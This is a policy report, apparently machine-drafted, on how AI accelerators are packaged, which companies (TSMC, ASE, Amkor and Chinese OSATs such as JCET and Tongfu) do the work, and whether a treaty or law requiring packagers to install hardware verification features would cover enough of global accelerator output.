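# Outsourced chip packagers, including Chinese firms, and the coverage of a packaging mandate for AI accelerators

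## What a chip packager does and what a packaging mandate would ask of it

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip for training or running artificial intelligence models, and Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known kind. Although sold as one chip, an accelerator is normally a single package of several dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a processed wafer. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) feed them data. A die is useless until it is connected to power, memory and a circuit board, and packagers are the companies that make those connections.

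People who work on verifying AI agreements are interested in packagers because every accelerator goes through one and few companies can do the work. A government, or several governments under a treaty, could order packagers to build a verification feature into each accelerator or to check that one is there. The order's effect would depend on whether packagers it doesn't cover could do the same work. Most public evidence about that comes from US export controls and the trade press, which were not written with verification in mind.

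### From finished wafer to tested accelerator

An accelerator starts at a foundry, a company that makes dies on wafers from other companies' designs. For nearly all advanced accelerators, the foundry is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. It uses the designer's file to make a wafer with many copies of the same die. Testing identifies the good copies, and dicing cuts the wafer into separate dies.

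At this point the foundry knows its customer, the number of wafers and the manufacturing process it used, but it may know little about what the die is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US export-control rule, notes that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyze the design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from that file. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never learn how many dies went into the product.

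Accelerators need 2.5D packaging, in which dies sit side by side on an interposer (a thin layer with very fine wiring) or on small embedded bridges of silicon. TSMC's family of 2.5D processes is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes its main variant step by step. The interposer is made first and contains no transistors, only layers of metal wiring and copper-filled holes that carry signals and power down through the silicon.

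The chip-on-wafer step comes next. A machine places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder that joins them. The packager fills the gaps with resin, molds more resin around the dies and polishes the top. It then turns the wafer over and grinds it down to about 100 micrometers to expose the copper-filled holes on the back.

The company that runs this step has the fullest view of the product. It can count the logic dies in each package, it handles the HBM itself, and it knows how many assemblies it has produced. It doesn't need the design file, only the size of the dies and the position of their contacts. But the number of dies is useful for judging how large a chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the density that the manufacturing process allows. If a process fits 100 million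 transistors into a square millimeter, a die of 250 square millimeters has 25 billion, which is below the 30 billion that is one of the rule's thresholds. Two such dies in one package have 50 billion. The foundry makes only dies that fall below the threshold, so only the packager sees that the finished chip exceeds it. The Bureau describes this technique in the rule as a way around export controls.

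In the on-substrate step, the packager adds solder bumps to the back of the interposer wafer, cuts the wafer into units and mounts each unit on a package substrate, the base that connects it to the circuit board. An industry analyst cited in 譚's *日月光成長加速！旗下矽品CoWoS、CPO背後貴人：輝達！*, a Taiwanese business magazine article, rates this step as easier than the chip-on-wafer step. A company that does only this step receives dies that someone else has already joined and molded in resin. It knows how many units it handled and for whom, but it has to rely on paperwork to know what is inside them, or on X-rays if someone pays for them.

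Final test is the first time the whole accelerator runs. The tester applies power, checks that logic and memory respond, and could read out an electronic identity if the chip has one. It usually runs test programs the designer supplied. The test does not show which data center the accelerator will go to or what model it will train there.

### Who does which step

Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies, or OSATs, package and test dies that other companies have made. ASE of Taiwan, its subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor matter most for accelerators. Foundries can also package chips, and TSMC packages a large share of the accelerator dies it makes. Integrated makers, most notably Intel, design, fabricate and package their own chips. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* describes assembly and test plants around the world where technicians carry out hundreds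 of steps on each package.

OSATs have experience with 2.5D work. Amkor (2018) was already advertising interposer packaging, chip-on-wafer and chip-on-substrate assembly, and test. Their weak point has been the interposer, which, according to Patel and colleagues, an OSAT has to buy from a foundry such as United Microelectronics Corporation. The limit may be volume more than skill. A former research head at SPIL, quoted in the article by 譚, recalls that before 2017 the company could make even the interposer, but only a few hundred pieces a month, and that Nvidia and AMD went elsewhere when they saw the number.

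One accelerator can pass through two or three of these companies. TSMC may do everything, or it may do the chip-on-wafer step and hand the rest to an OSAT working under its license. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports of a third arrangement, in which finished wafers go straight from TSMC to ASE or SPIL and the OSAT does both steps. In Arizona, TSMC has agreed to buy packaging and test services from a plant that Amkor plans to build near TSMC's own wafer factories. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) relays reports of back-end packaging orders moving from TSMC to Intel's plants in Malaysia.

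If the verification feature is a piece of silicon on the interposer, only the company that runs the chip-on-wafer step can install it. The company that runs the on-substrate step can check for the feature and reject the unit if it is missing, but can no longer add it. A rule that names only "the packager" would leave the two companies to argue about which of them it means.

### What a packaging mandate could require

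In this report, a packaging mandate is a law or international agreement that requires packagers of AI accelerators to add or check a verification feature, and forbids them to package any accelerator without it. A verification feature is anything that lets an outside party test a claim about a chip, for example that it is the chip listed in the register or that it was not used in a forbidden training run. Verification features are a type of hardware-enabled mechanism, which the think tank CNAS (2024) defines as a part of data-center AI hardware that serves a security or governance purpose. Some commercial products already use similar mechanisms, such as the one Apple uses in the iPhone to block unauthorized apps.

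The most demanding duty would be to add a security chiplet, a small separate die that monitors or controls the accelerator. A packager cannot do this alone, because the designer has to leave room for the chiplet and connect it to something worth monitoring, and the interposer has to carry the wires. If the accelerator can run without the chiplet, a dishonest owner can try to disconnect it.

A mandate could also have packagers bind an identity to each package. A physically unclonable function, for example, measures tiny manufacturing differences in a piece of hardware and turns them into a secret key. The packager or an inspector would enroll each finished unit in a register, and a later inspection could confirm that the unit in the rack is the one that left the plant. Or the packager could apply a tamper-evident seal, which would show marks if anyone opened the package. Heat makes sealing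 difficult, because a current accelerator can give off more than a kilowatt, so a seal between the chip and its cooler must be thin and conduct heat very well.

Two further duties need no new hardware. Packagers could report how many logic dies and HBM stacks they receive, how many accelerators they ship, and how many units they scrap. Suppose a foundry reports sending 1,000 good dies for a product that uses two per package, and the memory makers report sending 4,000 stacks for the same product, which uses eight. Those parts are enough for 500 accelerators, so a packager that reports 400 shipped and 30 scrapped has 70 to explain. Packagers could also refuse dies that arrive without papers showing where they were made and for whom. Both duties depend on honest records at the foundry and the memory makers, so if a mandate covered only packagers, there would be little to check their figures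 against.

As of October 2026, no packaging mandate appears to be in force anywhere. The nearest precedent is a Bureau of Industry and Security export-control rule that lets certain approved packagers vouch for how many transistors a finished chip contains and whether it has HBM. The rule doesn't require packagers to add anything to the package or provide a way to check the chip later.

### What researchers have proposed

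Proposals for international agreements tend to list packaging among the stages to monitor without discussing it in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests starting with HBM production and logic die fabrication, then following the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They consider this feasible because only a handful of packaging plants and chip factories exist and TSMC's packaging has no rival of comparable scale or yield.

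The same paper compares eight earlier proposals in a table. Six include some form of chip production tracking and three include inspections of chip factories, but the table has no row for inspections of packaging plants. "Production tracking" may cover packaging, but the table doesn't specify what inspectors would look for at a packager.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to describing a duty at the point of manufacture. They write that if chips are to report their own location, somebody has to make sure that new chips leave production with the right mechanisms and enough protection against tampering. A packager would be a natural place to check. Scher and Thiergart also judge that the vast majority of the verification approaches they survey need years of research and development first.

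Work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, covers the hardware in the most detail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the basic design, in which a guarantee processor checks claims about how the accelerator is used and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) write that the processor could be a standalone chiplet, part of another die or a plug-in device added to a finished accelerator. The enclosure could be as small as one chip, and they list early installation in the supply chain as an advantage of that size. A packager would then mount a guarantee chiplet during the chip-on-wafer step and close the enclosure before shipping the part. This role is inferred from the design, because Petrie and Aarne compare engineering options and do not propose duties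 for companies.

They also point out a weakness of adding anything at this stage, which is that somebody could divert a fraction of the dies before the guarantee processor goes in. This is much harder if the processor is part of the logic die, because the same mask prints both. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the accelerator die itself. At fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, even 10,000 blocks would need under 400 million transistors, a small fraction of the total in a modern accelerator. The packager would have nothing to add, and a die smuggled to an unenrolled packager would still carry its off-switch. However, the designer must cooperate from the start. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it would take one to four years to get integrated hardware into all leading designs, and 3.7 to 7.9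 years until such chips displace the older ones in frontier AI development.

Others would rather keep verification out of the package. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that tightening the security of on-chip features could delay the whole accelerator or change its supply chain, and turns to separate verification hardware outside the accelerator, which would require nothing of packagers.

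Papers on general chip security describe packagers less favorably. *AuthenTree* (2025), which covers systems built from chiplets, counts packaging facilities among the possible attackers because they could insert malicious circuits, produce more units than ordered or tamper with the assembly. *InterPUF* (2026), which proposes authenticating chiplets through the interposer, notes that a company assembling other firms' chiplets cannot modify them, so many defenses designed for single chips do not carry over. If packagers are possible attackers, a mandate needs inspectors in the plant as well as a duty on the company. The original *flex HEGs memo* (2024) put the security of the assembly chain outside its scope, and later proposals have only partly filled the gap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes flexHEGs, the feature packagers would install, as "conceptual".

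### Coverage, with three packagers

An enrolled packager is one that is subject to a packaging mandate and receives visits from inspectors under it. Coverage is the share of AI accelerators, measured by number or by computing power, that passes through enrolled packagers.

Suppose there are three packagers. A packages 600,000 accelerators a year and B packages 300,000, and both are enrolled. C packages 100,000 and is not enrolled. Coverage is 90 percent by number of accelerators. If C's accelerators have half the computing power of the others, coverage by computing power is just under 95 percent (900,000 out of 950,000, in units of A's chips). Coverage by computing power is usually more useful for an agreement about training large models, because it accounts for differences in power between chips.

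Neither figure is fixed. Suppose a designer dislikes the verification feature and moves an order for 200,000 accelerators from A to C. Coverage by number falls to 70 percent, even though no packager has left the scheme and nobody has broken a rule. The designer can do this only if C has enough spare capacity and can do the chip-on-wafer step at an acceptable yield, and if the foundry and the memory makers will ship to C.

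A packaging mandate would also leave out accelerators that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the pool of chips without built-in mechanisms grows for as long as deployment is delayed. At the output of the three packagers above, each year of delay would add another million chips.

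## Four views on whether packagers can carry a mandate

Writing by researchers, regulators and chip analysts on treaties, export controls and chip supply supports four views of a packaging mandate. The first is that so few companies can package accelerators that a short list would cover nearly all of them. The second is that the duty belongs on foundries, because there are even fewer of them. Third, several people who follow the Chinese chip industry think its packagers are skilled and mostly out of reach of US technology controls. If so, a mandate without China would leave a way to package accelerators outside it. Fourth, some analysts think Chinese accelerator makers run short of memory before they run short of packaging, in which case few accelerators could be made that way for now.

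### A short list of packagers

Koopmanschap and Barten make the clearest case for a short list, although they are writing about the whole supply chain. In their worst case, governments cannot track new chips and have to stop production instead. They think governments could do this because there are few packaging plants, chip factories and memory makers, which is also why they call tracking feasible. Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes this idea a rule by halting production at any facility where tracking is not feasible until the treaty's technical body accepts the monitoring there.

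Neither work proposes a packaging mandate. Carried over to one, the argument would run like this:

1. An accelerator does not work until a packager has joined its logic dies to memory.
2. Only a few companies can do this for current accelerators in large numbers.
3. Nobody could build up a new packager quickly or in secret.
4. So a mandate on those few companies would reach nearly every new accelerator.

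Koopmanschap and Barten support the second premise directly. On the third, they argue that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide today. This argument is about wafer factories and would have to be made separately for packaging lines.

A packaging mandate also depends more on packaging being concentrated than a treaty that monitors everything does. The draft treaty's commentary puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent. Inspectors who can count dies at TSMC can manage with many packagers, because they already know how many dies to look for. A mandate that works only at the packaging step doesn't benefit from TSMC's share of wafers, so it needs packaging itself to be concentrated.

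*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to arguing directly for a mandate. It proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states where companies make the latest AI chips. Because all of that production happens in the member states, they could require hardware security features in every such chip. The first purpose would be to make AI models harder to steal, and further features could include location verification and limits on networking. The proposal does not specify which company would install them. Its premise about production also applies only to the latest chips, so it excludes accelerators from Chinese factories that may be a few years behind but can still train a model.

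All three works avoid the question of what happens if China is unwilling to take part. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China lead the coalition together, although China has an emerging supply chain of its own, according to the treaty's commentary. The Secure Chips Agreement treats China as a possible destination for diverted chips. "Nearly every new accelerator" means something different in each work, though this does not refute the short-list argument.

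### A duty on foundries

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the case for foundries in its January 2025 rule, where it had to decide who should report on certain chip designers. It reasoned that only a few foundries can make the dies for controlled chips, and that those foundries can help verify the "much wider sets" of designers and OSATs they work with. In its view, having foundries file the reports keeps the burden small and puts it on the companies with the most useful information. According to Lin and Harithas's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, foundries under the rule collect the information, report it, and check what designers and packagers tell them about a chip's performance.

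The Bureau, which thinks there are many packagers, and the short-list view can both be right, because the Bureau is counting packagers of advanced chips and the short-list view is counting packagers of accelerators. The Bureau's rule applies to logic chips made on 16/14-nanometer processes or finer, and Lin and Harithas point out that this includes many chips with no connection to AI. A company that packages phone processors therefore belongs to the Bureau's wider set, even if it can't attach HBM to an interposer.

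The step from export reporting to verification is again an inference, and it is most convincing when the verification feature is part of the logic die, which the foundry makes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one such scheme, compliance-locked chips, in which security features inside the chip would provide the technical assurance. Before the scheme can work, the parties have to locate the chip factories and perhaps older computing clusters, but the paper does not list packaging plants among the sites they must find.

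The view is weaker when the fact does not exist until the chip is packaged. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body of the US chip industry, told the Bureau that only the company that packages a chip, not one that merely tests it, can validate the finished chip's transistor count. The association's members would like fewer duties, so its comments call for some caution. But the Bureau largely agrees on this point, since it says a foundry verifies the count by communicating with the packager.

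The association also raised a timing problem. Under the rule, a foundry in some cases obtains the packager's statement before it ships the wafers. No package exists yet, so the packager can only describe what it plans to build. Similarly, a foundry with a verification duty could check before shipping that the packager is enrolled, but not that it has installed the feature.

That suggests a version of the foundry view that may be stronger than the Bureau's own, in which foundries send accelerator dies only to enrolled packagers. There is some sign that a foundry can do this. Lin and Harithas cite reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders that would be packaged in Chinese facilities, even where the packager was an approved company. But this works only for foundries that cooperate. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes accelerator dies for Huawei, and a rule that TSMC obeys doesn't affect those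 dies.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. They estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to become most of the stock of chips. Anyone who wants verification soon therefore has a reason to prefer hardware that companies can add after the wafer leaves the foundry, though server makers might add it instead of packagers.

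American legislators have proposed imposing the duty at export instead. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require security mechanisms in high-performance AI chips before export. These might include periodic location checks through a server, or authentication in software. A similar draft amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), would have the government require, within a year of enactment, a mechanism for verifying a chip's location before export. Both drafts address mandates directly, and neither depends on counting packagers. But a duty that begins at export doesn't apply to a chip that stays in the country where it was made, and a Chinese accelerator in a Chinese data center is not a US export.

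### An open route through China

Asia Times and Epoch AI both state the premise of this view. Asia Times reports that US sanctions have seriously constrained China's progress in making wafers, but that China's large market presence and sophisticated technology in assembly, packaging and test make that half of chipmaking "relatively immune to US technology blocks". Epoch AI also calls packaging a strength for China. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and those firms have built up skill and scale. Epoch AI adds that export controls do not explicitly cover much of the equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins dies face to face through their copper pads.

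Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that export controls act on the flow of goods and cannot affect technology that a contract transferred years earlier. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD sold 85 percent of its only two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu. The sale included a permanent, irrevocable, royalty-free license to AMD's packaging technology, which the plants may use for any customer. A Tongfu filing from the same year names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as an important customer.

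All of these authors are writing about export controls or about competition with the United States. To get from there to a verification mandate takes three premises:

1. Chinese packagers can package AI accelerators, or soon will be able to.
2. Foreign governments cannot take that ability away.
3. Chinese packagers will not be enrolled unless China agrees to it.

It follows that a mandate without China leaves somewhere for unverified accelerators to be made.

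The second premise is the best defended, though Asia Times states it too broadly. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that the United States added equipment for advanced packaging to its country-wide restrictions in December 2024. Epoch AI's list of tools for hybrid bonding is more precise. It shows that the controls cover the machines that fill a die's vertical connections with metal and some of the machines that etch those connections, but not the bonding machines.

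The first premise needs the most support. A large share of the packaging market is weak evidence of ability in CoWoS-class packaging, because most packaging is much simpler. Hybrid bonding is also a different process from placing dies side by side on an interposer. Wilcox writes that the AMD license covers foundational processes on which advanced packaging builds, and that AMD has TSMC package its MI300X accelerator. Wilcox has also found no public record of Tongfu using the AMD technology for another customer. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes China's access to CoWoS packaging, HBM and advanced logic as severely constrained. That may refer more to TSMC's production lines than to what Chinese packagers can do themselves, but it is hard to reconcile with any claim that China has solved packaging.

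A treaty differs from an export control on the third premise. US law may be unable to take back what Tongfu has, but Chinese law could require Tongfu to install a verification feature, and a treaty could oblige China to pass such a law. A mandate could therefore cover packagers that are beyond American controls. Outsiders might not trust the result, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security bars companies with headquarters in China from its approved OSAT list because they risk "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. If that worry is justified, enrolling Chinese packagers would be of little use without inspectors in their plants.

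### Memory as the limit

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, make the best-known case that packaging is not what holds Chinese accelerators back. They forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025 for logic dies to stop being the bottleneck. HBM would run short instead, because Huawei was using up its foreign supply and CXMT, China's main memory maker, had barely begun to produce its own. They also report that China asked for looser controls on HBM in trade talks, but not for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This suggests that HBM was the tighter constraint, though negotiators also ask for what they think they can get. They conclude that China has no domestic accelerator industry without more foreign HBM.

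Epoch AI came to much the same view in 2026. It holds that China is strong in packaging and that memory limits Chinese output, and it called HBM the binding constraint on Huawei in the near term.

The reasoning is that the scarcest input limits output. If a country has enough logic dies for 1 million accelerators a year, enough packaging for 800,000 and enough HBM for 300,000, it will make 300,000, even if it loses half its packaging lines. On this reasoning, packagers outside the mandate do limited damage while they have little memory to package, and coverage may stay high without them. But if the memory supply grew to 900,000, output would rise to 800,000 and packaging would become the limit, so any claim that packaging doesn't matter applies only to a particular year.

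Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as CXMT expands, and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to then increasingly limit Huawei's total computing power. It also describes Huawei's plans up to 2028 as largely a packaging roadmap. SMIC's process will improve only slightly, so most of the promised gains have to come from larger dies and more dies in each package. Huawei's packaging partners would therefore become more important at about the time the memory shortage eases.

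Wilcox quotes a Chinese securities report from March 2026, according to which packaging capacity, rather than fabrication, limits the deployment of AI chips. The report was written for investors and, as Wilcox relays it, compares packaging with fabrication, not specifically with memory, so it contradicts Patel and colleagues less directly than it first appears to. Still, it shows that the question is unsettled in China too.

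Memory and packaging are also hard to separate. HBM is a stack of memory dies joined by vertical connections. The established memory makers outside China make the connections and do the stacking themselves, but in China, as Patel and colleagues note, JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to do this for CXMT's wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that back-end work could limit China's HBM supply even if CXMT and its peers can make suitable dies. The memory shortage may therefore partly be a shortage of packaging capacity at an earlier step. If packagers do the stacking, inspectors at a Chinese packager might see memory stacks being made as well as accelerators.

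Finally, Huawei can build an accelerator without HBM. Epoch AI thinks one version of Huawei's Ascend 950 probably uses slower memory, related to the kind in phones and laptops. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for leading language models, while Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the chip for the part of the work that needs less memory bandwidth. The chip has the same compute die as the version with faster memory, but a mandate that identified accelerators by their HBM would not cover it.

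### Which of them can be true together

A short list of packagers can cover most of the world's accelerator output and still leave a route through China open. If enrolled packagers handled 95 percent of 6 million accelerators a year, 300,000 would still go unverified. In the draft treaty's commentary, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents (computing power measured in units of Nvidia's H100 accelerator) are among the very largest AI data centers. If the unverified accelerators were each about as powerful as an H100, one year's output would fill more than two such sites. For an agreement that limits large training runs, the number of unverified accelerators may matter more than the percentage covered.

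The open route is also compatible with a memory shortage, as Epoch AI's position shows. The shortage makes the route narrow without closing it.

A government could regulate both foundries and packagers by requiring foundries to ship dies only to enrolled packagers and requiring those packagers to install the feature. Chinese production would be as much a problem for this rule as for a mandate on packagers alone, because SMIC can make the dies and Chinese packagers can package them.

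### Where the views part

Five questions of fact separate them.

1. *How concentrated is the capacity?* Koopmanschap and Barten rely on TSMC having no rival of similar scale. Their argument weakens with every other company that learns to package current accelerators in volume, even if TSMC stays far ahead.

2. *Can anyone run a list of packagers?* CSIS doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security has the capacity to enforce its own rules, although most of the examples Lin and Harithas give concern a companion rule on chip quotas. An inspectorate for packaging plants would need staff and technical skills that an office for processing export licenses may not have.

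3. *How many names would the list need?* The answer depends partly on what counts as a name. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the Bureau's rule does not specify whether a subsidiary of an approved packager is approved too. Inspectors visit plants, and one company may own several in different countries.

4. *What can Chinese packagers build?* Asia Times and Epoch AI describe a capable industry, and TrendForce describes severe constraints. The useful test is whether a Chinese packager can attach HBM and large logic dies to an interposer in volume and at an acceptable yield.

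5. *What else does Chinese production depend on?* If memory stays scarce, a mandate could leave China out for some years at a modest cost in coverage. If Epoch AI is right that the shortage eases by 2028, those years are few, and a new verification feature could take most of them to develop.

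## Who packages AI accelerators, and how fast capacity is growing outside TSMC

The case for a short list of packagers depends on how many companies can join large logic dies to HBM in volume. TSMC still leads by a wide margin, but it can't meet demand, and other companies are building their own lines. Public information about those lines comes mostly from earnings calls, market research and the trade press in Taiwan and South Korea, none of which cover verification.

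### The revenue ranking

Rankings of packagers usually go by revenue. TrendForce's *Top 10 OSAT Companies of 2024 Revealed* (2025) is the latest full ranking that is easy to find. The ten largest OSATs had combined revenue of $41.56 billion in 2024, up 3 percent from 2023. The last column below gives TrendForce's main explanations for each company's results, taken from a Taiwanese news report on the ranking, 聯合新聞網's *2024中國大陸封測業營收年成長雙位數 市場格局加速重塑*.

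| Rank | Company | Home | 2024 revenue ($ billion) | Change | Behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASE (including SPIL) | Taiwan | 18.54 | roughly flat | Weak recovery in phones, consumer goods, cars and industry |
| 2 | Amkor | United States | 6.32 | −2.8% | Weak demand for car electronics |
| 3 | JCET | China | 5.00 | +19.3% | Consumer electronics, PCs, mid-range phones |
| 4 | Tongfu | China | 3.32 | +5.6% | Communications and consumer chips; record sales at AMD, its main customer |
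| 5 | Powertech | Taiwan | 2.28 | about +1% | Flat memory packaging business |
| 6 | Huatian | China | 2.01 | +26% | Many customers inside China |
| 7 | WiseRoad | China | 1.56 | +5% | Local business left by firms withdrawing from China |
| 8 | Hana Micron | South Korea | 0.92 | +23.7% | Strong memory customers |
| 9 | King Yuan | Taiwan | 0.91 | −14.5% | Sale of a subsidiary in Suzhou |
| 10 | ChipMOS | Taiwan | 0.71 | +3.1% | Display driver chips |

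Almost nothing in that column concerns packaging accelerators. King Yuan comes closest, since TrendForce says the expansion of CoWoS brought it more testing work, but testing is not packaging. The ranking also leaves out TSMC, Intel and Samsung because they are not OSATs. A regulator who applied the mandate to the top five would cover a company that mainly packages memory and miss TSMC.

Revenue is a poor guide even for a company that does work on accelerators. ASE Technology Holding (2026) reports that wire bonding brought in 24 percent of its assembly and test revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This older method connects a die to its package with fine metal wires and can't provide the dense wiring an accelerator needs between logic and memory. ASE owns almost 25,000 wire-bonding machines. Testing brought in another 17 percent. The largest category, at 51 percent, combines several newer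 methods that serve phones as well as data centers.

ASE's work on AI chips is part of a business it calls LEAP, for leading-edge advanced packaging, which it expects to bring in about $4 billion in 2026. ASE's results so far and its fourth-quarter forecast imply total assembly and test revenue of roughly $17.5 billion for the year, so LEAP would account for a little under a quarter. But LEAP includes testing as well as packaging, and testing contributed about $350 million of its $1 billion growth in 2025, according to the summary in StatementDog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript of an ASE investor call.

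ASE, the largest OSAT in the world, expects $300 million in 2026 from "full process" work, in which it does both the chip-on-wafer step and the on-substrate step. That is less than 2 percent of its assembly and test revenue, so ASE is still a newcomer to the work that a packaging mandate would most need to cover.

### Companies by the step they perform

TSMC makes the interposers and most of the advanced logic dies that go on top of them, and it runs both CoWoS steps. Patel and colleagues explain that 2.5D packaging usually stayed with leading foundries because they could produce the interposer and had direct access to the most advanced silicon.

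ASE and SPIL do a large amount of on-substrate work for TSMC. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), an outlook from the market research firm IDC, attributes ASE's growth mainly to this work and to chip probing, which tests dies while they are still on the wafer. The news outlet CNA describes SPIL as a major packaging supplier for Nvidia's AI chips.

ASE's full-process work has so far been on products other than AI accelerators. Investment analysts cited in 聯合新聞網's *先進封裝續強 法人調高日月光投控獲利預估值及目標價* name three: Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice, which are general-purpose server processors, and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 network chip. These products are good evidence that ASE can join large dies, but a line that assembles them would need further qualification before it could attach HBM to a current GPU. Zeng expects custom AI chips to follow.

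StatementDog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of Amkor's July call, lists four 2.5D products due to be in volume production in 2026. Another four use high-density fan-out, which connects dies through thin layers of wiring without a full silicon interposer. The largest program is a data-center processor. Amkor also does on-substrate work under license from TSMC.

Intel's EMIB process places small silicon bridges inside the package substrate, under the edges of neighboring dies, while its Foveros process stacks dies on top of one another. An EMIB package needs no interposer wafer, so it has no chip-on-wafer step in TSMC's sense. A mandate that applied to "the company that runs the chip-on-wafer step" would therefore miss an accelerator built with EMIB. A safer mandate would name the company that joins the logic dies to HBM, whatever process it uses.

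Even then, two companies may be involved. Tien Wu, ASE's chief operating officer, said in July that ASE was working with customers on alternatives that include EMIB. He saw no conflict if another company supplied the substrate with the bridges and ASE did the assembly (StatementDog, *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). If a verification circuit sat in one of the bridges, the substrate's maker would have to put it there, and ASE could only check for it.

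Samsung makes logic dies and HBM and has its own 2.5D packaging processes, so it could in principle build an accelerator without another packager. Zeng reports that Samsung has won orders for AI accelerators, including one from Nvidia, but these are foundry orders, and Samsung may not package the chips. Few public figures are available on Samsung's accelerator packaging.

Powertech, fifth in the ranking, mainly packages memory, and TrendForce judged in its 2024 review that the company's advanced packaging was still in transition. Powertech may start packaging accelerators, but there is little public evidence so far that it does so in volume. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry, can supply interposers to OSATs. Chen and Chen, citing equipment suppliers, report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that UMC, ASE and Amkor were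 expanding CoWoS-type capacity in December 2025.

### How the work left TSMC

OSATs tried 2.5D packaging long before the AI boom. Before 2017, SPIL had a line that made a few hundred pieces a month. This was too small for Nvidia and AMD, and the work went to TSMC, though never entirely. In November 2021 the trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported that TSMC was handing part of its CoWoS production to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. Ho and Ke write in *TSMC outsources part of CoWoS packaging production to OSATs* that this applied particularly to low-volume custom products.

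From 2023, orders for AI accelerators exceeded what TSMC could package. TSMC first outsourced more of the on-substrate step, which ASE, SPIL and Amkor had long done under its license. It kept the chip-on-wafer step in-house until demand forced it to outsource some of that too. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese financial site MoneyDJ, reported that TSMC had excluded Chinese companies and chosen SPIL's plant in central Taiwan. The first orders were for CoWoS-S, the version with a single silicon interposer. SPIL could also make CoWoS-L, a more advanced version in which small silicon bridges perform part of the interposer's function.

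SPIL's CoWoS-related capacity at the time was about 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a year, or around 4,000 a month, perhaps ten times that of its early line. According to Li in *TSMC's go-to partner for AI demand*, by October 2024 SPIL had taken on chip-on-wafer work alongside Amkor and was investing $13 million to expand, but volumes remained limited.

According to TrendForce, the Korean newspaper ETNews cited sources in August 2026 as saying that TSMC had decided to send considerably more of the chip-on-wafer step to OSATs, including ASE. The packagers were already ordering equipment for new lines and discussing purchases from South Korean suppliers, mainly of machines for cutting wafers and interposers and for bonding dies. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* describes the same shift and says it involves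 a "significant portion" of TSMC's core packaging processes.

Both outlets are Korean and were interested in what the decision meant for Korean equipment makers, so they may have shared some sources. The equipment orders are the more persuasive evidence, because a packager would be unlikely to buy bonding machines for a chip-on-wafer line without expecting work for it. How much work TSMC will hand over, and for which chips, is not public.

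### Wafers that bypass TSMC's packaging lines

When TSMC outsources a step, it chooses the packager and can set conditions, but in a second arrangement the chip designer makes that choice. In June 2026 the Taiwanese outlet Mirror Daily, relayed by TrendForce, reported that ASE and SPIL were using part of their 2026 budget to build their own chip-on-wafer lines, with backing from customers such as AMD. According to the outlet's sources, the chip designers proposed sending finished wafers directly from TSMC to these companies for both CoWoS steps because TSMC was short of capacity.

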